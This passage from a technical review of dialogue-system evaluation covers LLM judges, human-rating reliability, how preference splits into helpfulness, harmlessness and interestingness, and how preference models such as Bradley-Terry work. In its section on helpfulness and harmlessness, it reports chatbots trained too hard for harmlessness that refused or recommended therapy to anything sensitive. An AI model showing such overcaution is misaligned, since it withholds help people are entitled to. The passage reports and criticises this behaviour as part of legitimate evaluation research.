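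The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a research competition, set a harder test with newer chatbots. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and its results. Undergraduates chatted with one of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about assigned topics such as finding an apartment, and then completed a survey. The competing metrics had to predict the students' ratings of ten qualities in 120 test conversations, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

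The best result, an average Spearman correlation of 0.168, came from the organisers' own baseline, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that rated all ten qualities in one answer. Even this figure is too high, because the organisers ignored minus signs in case a team had reversed a scale. With the signs included, the average is about 0.12.

Part of the problem may be that the students and the model answered different questions. The table paraphrases some of them:

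| Quality | Question for the students | Question for the baseline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | How repetitive was the chatbot? | Does it avoid unnecessary repetition? | 0.39 |
| Overall | How was the conversation? | How good was the chatbot overall? | 0.38 |
| Relevance | Do its replies address the context well? | Are all its replies relevant to what came before? | 0.23 |
| Curiosity | How much did it try to get to know you? | Does it explore the topic further? | 0.23 |
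| Empathy | Did it have genuine empathy? | Does it show understanding and compassion? | 0.06 |
| Proactivity | Does it move the conversation across topics? | Does it anticipate the user's needs? | −0.02 |
| Trust | Does it seem trustworthy? | Does it seem trustworthy? | −0.11 |

A student who thinks that no machine has genuine empathy could give a low rating to a chatbot whose words were compassionate. The two questions about proactivity have little in common. But different wording can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about trust match and the answers to them are negatively correlated.

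*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a competing team, describes other faults in the data. Only one person had rated each conversation. Of the 185 development conversations, 54 had ratings for all ten qualities. The relevance scale ran from 0 to 100 in those conversations, although most scores were between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test set. A change of scale can mislead a model trained on the ratings, and the team's trained models did much worse on the test set than during development. It doesn't explain the baseline's weak result, since a Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the ratings within the test set.

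The most worrying result is that all the automatic metrics scored Mistral highly relative to the other chatbots, while the students ranked it much lower. Mendonça and colleagues suspect that this disagreement explains much of the fall in correlations between the development and test sets. Averaging over a chatbot's conversations reduces random error, so an error shared by every metric looks more like a bias towards something in Mistral's style that the students didn't value. The sample is small, with 120 conversations across six chatbots, and because the judges were limited in size, the result may not apply to larger ones.

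### Larger judges in 2026

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to rate conversations in which a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software, helps a simulated user fix a problem. The model scored coherence from 1 to 3. For the top score, each of the agent's messages had to follow from the conversation, and together they had to lead towards a solution. An agent could lose a point if its replies made sense but it never asked for a missing detail. This definition of coherence is broader than what an entailment-based metric can measure.

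The researchers compared the judge with human ratings of 360 conversations, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was only 0.51 for coherence and 0.70 for naturalness. But when they averaged the scores for each system, the judge put 84.3% of 51 pairs of systems in the same order as people did for coherence, and all 42 pairs for naturalness.

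Part of the improvement comes from averaging, but the comparison was also made easier by including only pairs with a statistically significant difference in the human ratings. Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve systems, the coherence test left out 15 of the closest. A developer comparing two similar versions of a chatbot may well have a pair like those.

Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, can also be low when nearly every conversation is good. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o rate emotional-support conversations from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and support. For one version of a chatbot, GPT-4o's rating matched the human rating exactly 86.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.19. For another version, exact agreement was only 70%, but kappa was 0.57.

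The reason is a ceiling effect. Human ratings of the first version were mostly at or near the maximum, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and the ratings varied too little to reveal much correlation. Neither the 86.7% agreement nor the 0.19 correlation shows whether the judge could recognise a bad conversation. Testing that would require conversations of more varied quality.

### Is the judge or the data at fault?

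A stronger model doesn't guarantee a high correlation with human ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge tested in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), but its correlations were only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt. Correlations this low could come from a poor judge or from human ratings that are mostly noise. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges correlated better with people on qualities where people agreed more with one another, although part of this pattern came from qualities on which almost every item had received the same rating.

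Human agreement gives a rough limit on how well a judge can do. If reliability is the correlation one would expect between two independent sets of human ratings, then even a judge that perfectly tracked the raters' shared opinion would reach only about

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings).

For example, a reliability of 0.49 gives a limit of 0.70. A judge that scores far below the limit is making errors of its own, while one close to it can't score much higher on that data.

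By this standard, the judge accounts for most of the disagreement with human ratings in *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks through conversation. Human ratings of coherence in 60 conversations had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.687. Alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa, and treating it as the reliability of one person's ratings puts the limit at about 0.83. The judge's Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.457. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could plausibly be a little over 0.6, but not 0.83. *T1-Bench* still describes the agreement as good enough for its benchmark.

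Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, but it means something very different. Ratings from their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a correlation of 0.546 with human ratings of consistency across 54 conversations. The five human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.521, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

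Even a judge that does this well can be too strict or too lenient, because correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. When Kamoi and colleagues asked about specific faults, o4-mini marked 42 turns as unclear in intent, while the human raters marked 9.8 on average, yet the correlation for that fault was 0.67. In Sunkavalli's study, judges with similar correlations gave average grades up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Setting a pass mark, such as 4 out of 5, is therefore risky without first comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

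Sometimes the human ratings are too unreliable to support any conclusion. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) studied practice consultations between medical students and patients, some recorded and some generated by language models. Two people rated each of 12 dialogues. Their coherence ratings had an intraclass correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Yet GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating.

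If the human ratings were noise, no judge could reliably reach a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with them. The Spearman correlation was only 0.45, which suggests that one or two extreme dialogues may have raised the Pearson figure. With only 12 dialogues, the estimate of human agreement is also uncertain. The high correlation is weak evidence that the judge works, just as a low one would have been weak evidence that it doesn't.

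More concrete questions gave clearer results in some of the same consultations, where the judge also completed a checklist of what the student doctor had done, such as asking about allergies. The judge's agreement with human evaluators was 0.41 across 67 recorded consultations, and 0.85 across those that involved only talking to a patient, with no documents to interpret.

The DSTC12 data contain only one rating per conversation, so nobody can calculate how reliable the ratings are or how much of the low average correlation is due to noise. If a second person rated a few dozen of the conversations, that would give an estimate, although an outside reader may judge a conversation differently from the student who took part in it.

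## What does human preference contain that one metric leaves out?

Even a perfect metric for coherence would give good scores to a very dull chatbot. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) cites a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% for making sense in context, higher than some large dialogue models, but few people would choose to talk to it.

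One explanation is that people weigh several qualities at once when they choose between two replies: how helpful, harmless and interesting each one is. If so, a metric that measures only one of these qualities can agree with people only to a limited extent, however accurate it is. The limit depends on how much each quality contributes to the preference and how closely the qualities are correlated.

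### Helpful, harmless and interesting

The definitions of helpful and harmless come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, who proposed three criteria for an AI assistant:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can. It asks for details it needs and ideally redirects an ill-informed request. Someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, for example, might get a suggestion to try another approach.
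- An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and doesn't misrepresent what it knows or can do.
- A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. What counts as harmful varies between cultures and depends on who is asking and where.

Askell and colleagues call the criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expect the best behaviour to be a compromise between them.

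The definition of interesting comes from Google's LaMDA, a family of chatbots. Crowdworkers gave each reply up to three yes-or-no labels. A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it wouldn't fit many other conversations. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is a specific answer to "I love Eurovision", but "Me too" alone is not. A reply is interesting if it would probably grab the reader's attention or make them curious, or if it is surprising, funny or perceptive.

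Thoppilan and colleagues added a third label, interestingness, because sensibleness and specificity were no longer enough. A chatbot asked how to throw a ball could say that you pick it up and then throw it. That answer is sensible and specific, but an explanation of how to swing your arm would be much more satisfying. The team measured safety separately because a chatbot can do well on all three labels and still be unsafe.

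The three labels can't be independent, because of how the team collected them. If a reply wasn't sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, and if it wasn't specific, it couldn't be interesting. Suppose 80% of replies are sensible and 60% are specific. Since every specific reply is also sensible, the labeling rule alone produces a correlation of 0.61 between the two labels.

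Both lists describe what developers want from a chatbot. Neither shows whether people choose responses based on these qualities, or how much each quality matters to them.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Evidence that a preference can have separate parts comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately. They talked to language models and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"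 meant. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

The team then trained preference models, which learn to predict such choices, on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance at predicting choices of the other kind.

An accuracy well below 50% means that the model tends to prefer the reply that people rejected. For example, if a user asks how to break into a car, a model that has learned only to reward helpfulness will prefer a reply that explains how over one that declines. A metric for one part of preference can therefore do worse than chance on conversations where people's choices depend on another part.

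The conflict is probably milder in ordinary use, because the crowdworkers in the second task were looking for requests where being helpful would be harmful. When someone asks for a soup recipe, both replies are likely to be harmless, so the more helpful one should win.

Even so, the conflict affected the chatbots trained with these models. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A chatbot can easily learn to score very well for harmlessness by saying "I can't answer that".

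The way the team collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good answers to bad requests, such as explanations of why the request is harmful. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

Honesty is harder to separate out. The team told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. They were rewarding replies for looking honest, which only partly overlaps with being honest.

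### Which behaviours go with a good conversation?

The studies discussed so far start from a list of desirable qualities, whereas Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, started from conversations and asked which features predicted how much people liked a conversation overall.

The study used 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots: Blender2, a version of Blender designed to avoid contradictions, a chatbot that looks up facts, and Emora, a general chatbot from Emory University. Two other chatbots were tried but dropped because they couldn't hold a satisfying conversation. The users were 46 undergraduates, who could talk about anything. After each conversation, which lasted about 30 turns, they rated its quality from 1 to 5. After every second conversation, they also said which of the last two was better.

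Paid evaluators who hadn't taken part in the conversations then gave each one 40 labels. Sixteen came from the team's own method, ABC-Eval, in which evaluators mark whether each chatbot reply shows a particular behaviour, such as ignoring what the user just said. The other 24 came from three older methods, in which evaluators rated every turn, rated the whole conversation, or compared two conversations. Each of these methods covered the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and engagingness.

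The team measured each label's importance by how well that label alone predicted the student's verdict. The verdicts and the labels came from different people, so a halo effect couldn't have produced the relationship. The table shows the results for twelve of the behaviours. Its last column shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots had a statistically significant difference on that label.

| Behaviour in a reply | Predicts the student's verdict? | Pairs of chatbots separated |
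|---|---|---|
| Contradicts common sense | Yes, among the strongest | 2 |
| Shows empathy | Yes | 3 |
| Lacks empathy | Yes | 5 |
| Ignores the user | Yes | 2 |
| Is irrelevant | Yes | 2 |
| Contradicts the chatbot's earlier words | Yes | 5 |
| Contradicts the user's earlier words | Yes | 1 |
| Repeats information | Yes | 3 |
| Uses facts correctly | Poorly | 5 |
| Gets facts wrong | Poorly | 6 |
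| States the chatbot's preferences | Poorly | 4 |
| Describes the chatbot's life | Poorly | 2 |

Displays of knowledge predicted quality poorly, but mistakes about common knowledge were among the best predictors. A student having a casual chat may not care whether the chatbot knows when a film came out, but will notice if it says it ate breakfast at the bottom of the sea.

A metric can detect reliable differences between chatbots in something that users hardly care about. Factual errors separated all six pairs of chatbots but were only weakly related to which conversations people liked, while commonsense errors were closely related to quality even though they separated only two pairs.

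The team next used stepwise regression to test whether the labels contributed distinct information or repeated one another. For each evaluation method, they fitted a model that predicted the student's verdict from all the labels except the evaluators' rating of overall quality. They then removed one label at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal worsened the fit least. Removing a label noticeably worsens the fit only if that label carries information the remaining ones do not.

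Most of the behaviours that predicted quality well on their own also added predictive information that the others did not. This was especially true of empathy and its absence, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance, commonsense errors and ignoring the user. Together, the behaviours explained more of the variation in quality than any of the older methods. They had the advantage of more predictors, sixteen against seven, although the team chose which to remove using a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors.

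The evaluators' ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more. Someone who rates a conversation for eight qualities may base all eight ratings on one overall impression, as some language models appeared to do in the previous section. Evaluators may be able to distinguish parts of preference in individual replies that look inseparable in ratings of whole conversations.

This is good evidence that the quality of a conversation has several distinct parts, but the list itself may be out of date. The team chose the chatbots in October 2021. Between 15% and 20% of their replies contradicted common sense, and about 10% ignored the user. If newer chatbots rarely make these errors, the errors can't explain why people like one conversation more than another. Offensive replies were already rare in these conversations, and fewer than 1% of replies were hard to interpret. The users were also students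 with no particular task, so it is unsurprising that empathy mattered more than facts. The result might be quite different for people who wanted practical help, such as with their taxes.

### Worse on most qualities, but people keep talking

Users may care about some qualities more than others, so the chatbot that comes out ahead on most qualities may not be the one they most want to talk to. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gives a possible example. As part of HALIE, a framework for testing language models in use, 189 crowdworkers talked to one of four models about everyday social situations and then marked the replies.

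Three of the four models were versions of GPT-3, including TextDavinci and Davinci. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci to follow instructions, while Davinci was the original model without that training.

| Measure | TextDavinci | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 93% | 92% |
| Sensible | 94% | 89% |
| Specific | 83% | 92% |
| Emotionally or socially aware | 37% | 24% |
| Interesting | 36% | 27% |
| Didn't put the user off talking again | 91% | 91% |
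| Willing to talk again (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.80 |

TextDavinci was better than Davinci on every quality except specificity, but users were equally inclined to keep talking to both models. Lee and colleagues suggest that Davinci's specific replies made up for its other faults. When they gave both models the message "I have a cat" five times, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time. Davinci's replies included "Tell me more about your cat" and "What kind of cat?", but also "This sentence is false."

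The evidence is weaker than the matching percentages suggest. The 91% is the share of replies that users didn't mark as putting them off, not the share that made them want to continue. All four models scored between 87% and 91%, so the question barely distinguished between them. TextDavinci did better when users rated how willing they were to talk to the chatbot again, but the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The study shows that doing better on most qualities doesn't reliably determine which chatbot people prefer, but it doesn't establish that specificity was the reason.

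### How well can a metric for one part do?

The argument can be turned into a number with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose preference P is the sum of helpfulness H, harmlessness S and interestingness I, and that these three are independent and have the same variance, which we can set to 1:

P = H + S + I

The variance of P is then 3. A perfect measure of helpfulness is H itself, and its covariance with P is 1, since H is unrelated to the other two parts. Its correlation with preference is

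r = 1 / (√1 × √3) = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Real raters are also inconsistent. If we add random noise with the same variance as one of the parts, the variance of the ratings rises to 4 and the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. Under these assumptions, even an ideal metric for one part couldn't correlate better with the ratings.

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, we can convert these correlations into pairwise accuracy:

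accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A metric that perfectly measured a third of preference would pick the preferred reply about 70% of the time without the noise and 67% with it.

The 0.58 correlation depends on the parts having equal variances. If an independent part accounts for a share s of the variance in preference, a perfect measure of that part has a correlation of √s with preference. The correlation is 0.71 for a part that accounts for half the variance and 0.32 for one that accounts for a tenth.

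The limit is lower when the parts conflict. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.5, as they might in conversations where users ask for dangerous things. The variance of P falls to 2 and the covariance of H with P falls to 0.5, so even a perfect measure of helpfulness has a correlation with P of only 0.5/√2, or 0.35.

### What if the parts go together?

One objection is that the parts aren't independent, since weak chatbots tend to be bad at all of them. A reply that makes no sense is neither helpful nor interesting, so a coherence metric measures something that two of the three parts share. If every pair of parts had a correlation of 0.5, a perfect measure of one part would have a correlation of 0.82 with the whole, which would be good enough for many purposes.

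This is a serious objection, and it explains why simple metrics sometimes do well. But it holds only while chatbots differ in coherence. To see why, suppose that coherence C contributes to both helpfulness and interestingness, and that each part also has its own independent component with variance 1:

H = C + a, S = b, I = C + d

Preference is then 2C + a + b + d. If v is the variance of coherence among the replies, the correlation between a perfect coherence metric and preference is

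r = 2√v / √(4v + 3).

When coherence varies as much as the other components (v = 1), this is 0.76. When nearly all replies are coherent and the variance falls to a tenth of that, it is 0.34, and at a hundredth it is 0.11. The metric still measures coherence perfectly, and people dislike incoherent replies as much as before, but too few of those replies remain for coherence to explain many choices.

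In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 metrics on ten datasets. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also recognises synonyms, had Spearman correlations of 0.39 and 0.27 with human ratings on two datasets of replies from simple chatbots. On three datasets that used better chatbots, its correlations were 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap can detect replies full of irrelevant words but is of little use for judging replies from better systems. The datasets also differ in topic, so chatbot quality may not fully explain the drop.

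The qualities that make up human preference may become less correlated as chatbots improve. If helpfulness and interestingness were correlated mostly because incoherent replies had neither, the correlation will weaken once incoherent replies are rare. A metric that agreed well with people on older chatbots therefore needs testing again on current ones.

### Does adding more metrics help?

In the simple model, perfect measures of two of the three independent parts of preference would together have a correlation of 0.82 with it, and perfect measures of all three would match it exactly, apart from rater noise. In practice, evaluators have to decide which metrics to include and how much weight to give each.

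Researchers have been fitting such weights since at least 1997, when Walker and colleagues published *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. It treats user satisfaction as the thing to predict and combines measures of success and cost:

performance = α × N(success) − Σ wᵢ × N(costᵢ)

The costs are measures such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of errors. N puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from linear regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so researchers don't have to guess how much a delay matters compared with a failed booking.

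The approach can give weight only to what somebody has measured. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied it to conversations between librarians and library users, and found that success and costs alone didn't predict satisfaction well. It helped to include how often the two people talked over each other when they weren't discussing the task, which the researchers took as a sign of rapport. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* argues that the framework can't assess modern chatbots well because they are too complex, and that it is now used much less in practice.

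Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to judge whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements. The programmers' agreement with Copilot's answers averaged about 3.3 out of 4, but Copilot's verdicts on whether requirements were met had an F1 score of only 0.38 against experts' verdicts.

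The team started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and removed them one at a time until only three, all significant, remained. Task success was the last one removed. Satisfaction was lower when replies were longer (a weight of −0.58) and when more turns gave information (−0.49), and higher when the assistant took the initiative (+0.42).

These weights are uncertain because the regression used only 32 dialogues. Chance may have influenced which of the 21 predictors the regression kept, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect of task success. The number of turns that gave information also correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so its weight may simply mean that people were less satisfied after long conversations. The team warns against training an assistant to maximise this formula, because doing so would probably produce wrong answers that sound more convincing.

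For open-domain dialogue, the best-known attempt to set weights systematically is probably Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*. They built five groups of metrics, for fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. For each quality that people had rated in 14 development datasets, they measured each metric's correlation with the human ratings, replaced negative correlations with zero and calculated

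weight = correlation^d / (sum of correlation^d over all the metrics).

A larger d gives more of the weight to the best metrics. With d = 2, which worked best, three metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The team averaged the weights for each quality over the datasets that included it.

The method came first in the open-domain evaluation task of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.31 on five new datasets. Equal weights gave 0.28, so tuning the weights helped only a little. Choosing a separate d for each quality in each dataset gave slightly worse results on the new data, so weights that fit one set of conversations closely may not suit another. On one dataset, the winning method's correlation was 0.12, while the third-placed team reached 0.26.

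Removing metrics from the combination showed how much they overlapped. The average correlation fell to 0.28 without topic coherence, to 0.29 without relevance, and to 0.11 without both. Each compensated for the loss of the other, so the five groups of metrics provided fewer than five kinds of information. Removing specificity made almost no difference, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the many replies in the test data that were very specific but irrelevant to the conversation.

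Yeh and colleagues combined metrics in the simplest way, by averaging them. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on six datasets. USR combines models of fluency, relevance and the use of knowledge, and DEB is a BERT model trained to tell relevant replies from deliberately misleading ones.

| Metric | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | DSTC6 |
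|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| USR and DEB, averaged | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| All metrics, averaged | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Best single metric | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The average of USR and DEB beat both metrics on three datasets and fell between them on the other three. The average of all the metrics beat the best single metric on only two datasets, and on DailyDialog it did less than half as well. Still, the best single metric changed with almost every dataset, and a developer with no human ratings can't know which it will be. Averaging all the metrics is a reasonable choice for that developer, but the result isn't close to a measure of preference.

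Choosing the best method for each quality in advance isn't reliable either. In the twelfth Challenge, Elizabeth and colleagues submitted a hybrid that used either a trained model or a prompted one for each of the ten qualities, whichever had done better during development. It tied for last among their own entries, though this may be partly because the rating scales changed between the development and test data.

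### Why fixed weights fail

Better metrics would improve all these combinations, but they alone wouldn't solve the problem that the right weights depend on the conversation. Suppose one reply scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for interestingness, and another scores 2 and 4. Most people will choose the first if the user has asked when a tax return is due, but they may well choose the second if the user is chatting about the weekend. A formula with fixed weights favors the same kind of reply both times, so it will be wrong in one of the conversations.

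More complicated formulas have the same problem if their only inputs are the scores for the parts, because those scores are identical in the two conversations. The formula also has to account for what the conversation is about. A helpfulness metric could do some of this, for example by giving both replies similar scores when nobody has asked for help, but then its scores already reflect a judgment about how much helpfulness matters.

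Harmlessness fits a weighted sum particularly badly because, as Bai and colleagues point out, it often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. In a sum, thoroughness and wit can offset the danger of a reply. A very large weight on harmlessness would prevent this, but it would also make tiny differences in harmlessness decisive in everyday conversations, and a chatbot that recommends therapy to anyone with a complaint would score well. LaMDA avoids the sum by first filtering out candidate replies that seem unsafe and then choosing the best of the rest. This works if the filter uses the right threshold, which depends on the conversation.

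The alternative is to learn the combination from people's choices, using a model that takes the conversation as well as the replies as input. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness could do well on both. They suggest that such a model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly. Larger models were better at handling both. When they increased the weight on harmlessness in training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

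## How does a preference model turn human choices into a score?

A preference model takes a conversation and a possible reply, and gives the reply a single number. Developers train it on people's choices until the replies people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The earliest attempts to learn such a score used ratings instead of choices, and their failures help explain the current method.

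### Learning from ratings: ADEM

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) collected appropriateness ratings from 1 to 5 for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. The replies came from three chatbots and people, so they ranged from nonsense to good conversation. The team then trained a model, ADEM, to predict the ratings.

ADEM converts the conversation, a reference reply and the reply to be scored into vectors, c, r and r̂, and calculates

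score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how well it matches the reference. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to minimise the squared difference between the score and the human rating. The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5.

On 616 test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. But developers need a metric that works on chatbots whose replies were not in its training data. When the team left one source of replies out of that data, the correlation on replies from that source averaged only 0.13. Some drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality, but 0.13 is too low to be useful.

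Lowe and colleagues also noticed that ADEM rarely gave extreme scores, which they attributed to training with squared error. Suppose a reply is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5. A prediction of 3 is off by two points either way, for a squared error of 4. A prediction of 5 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8, so predicting 3 gives the lower expected error.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, showed how little the scores could mean. They took Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, altered them, and gave both versions to ADEM:

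| Reply | ADEM's average score |
|---|---|
| The original reply | 2.75 |
| The same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The same words, jumbled | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

A stock greeting easily outscored the original reply, even though the original was also the reference and should have been almost impossible to beat. Because these scores are averages, reversing the words may have raised some individual scores and lowered others, but a good metric would have lowered nearly all of them.

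Sai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the formula. For a fixed conversation and reference, the score is a linear function of r̂. A reply whose vector lies halfway between those of two good replies therefore gets a score halfway between theirs, even if it is nonsense. The vectors were also close together, which made it hard for ADEM to give different replies different scores.

### From Reddit votes to comparisons

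Ratings are expensive, and ADEM had only a few thousand. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used reactions people had already left on Reddit. For each comment, they recorded its upvotes minus its downvotes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest exchange that followed.

These counts alone are a poor measure of quality. A dull comment in a busy forum can get more votes than a brilliant one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more attention than late ones. The team therefore compared only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other and had clearly different counts. It trained its models, called DialogRPT, on 133 million pairs, some of which contrasted a human reply with a random or machine-generated one.

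The three kinds of reaction reflected different qualities in a reply. For example, all three models gave "Me too!" the lowest score as a reply to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). A reply that invited a discussion of how the technology works scored highest for a long exchange, while a link to a textbook scored highest for votes. The model trained on votes predicted the other two reactions poorly. The team combined the models into a single preference score for chatbot replies, using human choices between paired replies, with five judges for each of 1,000 pairs.

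Comparisons have a similar advantage when paid raters make the judgments. Suppose a lenient rater gives two replies 5 and 4, and a strict rater gives them 3 and 2. A model trained on the raw ratings has to fit both the strict rater's 3 for the better reply and the lenient rater's 4 for the worse one. If the raters only choose the better reply, they agree. In *Lecture 8* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert says that almost everyone now trains on pairs and keeps ratings, if at all, as extra information.

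A choice between two replies doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were terrible. It also doesn't show how much better the winner was, unless raters use a graded scale. Anthropic's early data collection used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce such answers to a winner and a loser before training.

### The Bradley-Terry model

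The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score r, and that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that people prefer A is 0.73.

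In a modern preference model, r comes from a large language model. Normally such a model ends in a layer that predicts the next word. Developers replace this with a layer that outputs one number, computed from the model's internal representation at the end of the reply. They then train the model as follows:

1. Show people a conversation with two possible replies, and record which one they choose.
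2. Have the model score each reply separately, given the same conversation.
3. Calculate the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small if the model gave the human's choice a high probability.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

This is called minimising the negative log-likelihood. DialogRPT's loss has the same form, with the comment that got more feedback as the chosen reply. The table shows the loss for three score differences:

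| r(A) − r(B) | P(A preferred) | Loss if the human chooses A | Loss if the human chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 when the human prefers the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the human prefers the other. In both cases, training shifts the score difference in favour of the human's choice. The size of the loss gradient with respect to that difference equals the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

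The loss also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 73% of people prefer A. Scoring A 1 point above B then gives an average loss of 0.58, the lowest possible. Scoring A 3 points above B gives 0.86, because the loss is much larger for the 27% who choose B. If enough people have judged similar pairs, the difference in scores can therefore reflect how divided they are as well as which reply most of them would choose.

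The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same message, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to that message would change none of the probabilities. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and training does not guarantee that a recipe scored 1.2 is as good as tax advice scored 1.2.

### Sparrow: separate models for preference and rules

Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind that answers questions and can search the web, shows how such a model works in practice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, showed raters an unfinished conversation and several possible replies, typically four, and asked them to choose the best. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to more than two replies:

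P(reply i chosen) = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rⱼ), summed over all the replies shown

With two replies, this is the same as the sigmoid formula.

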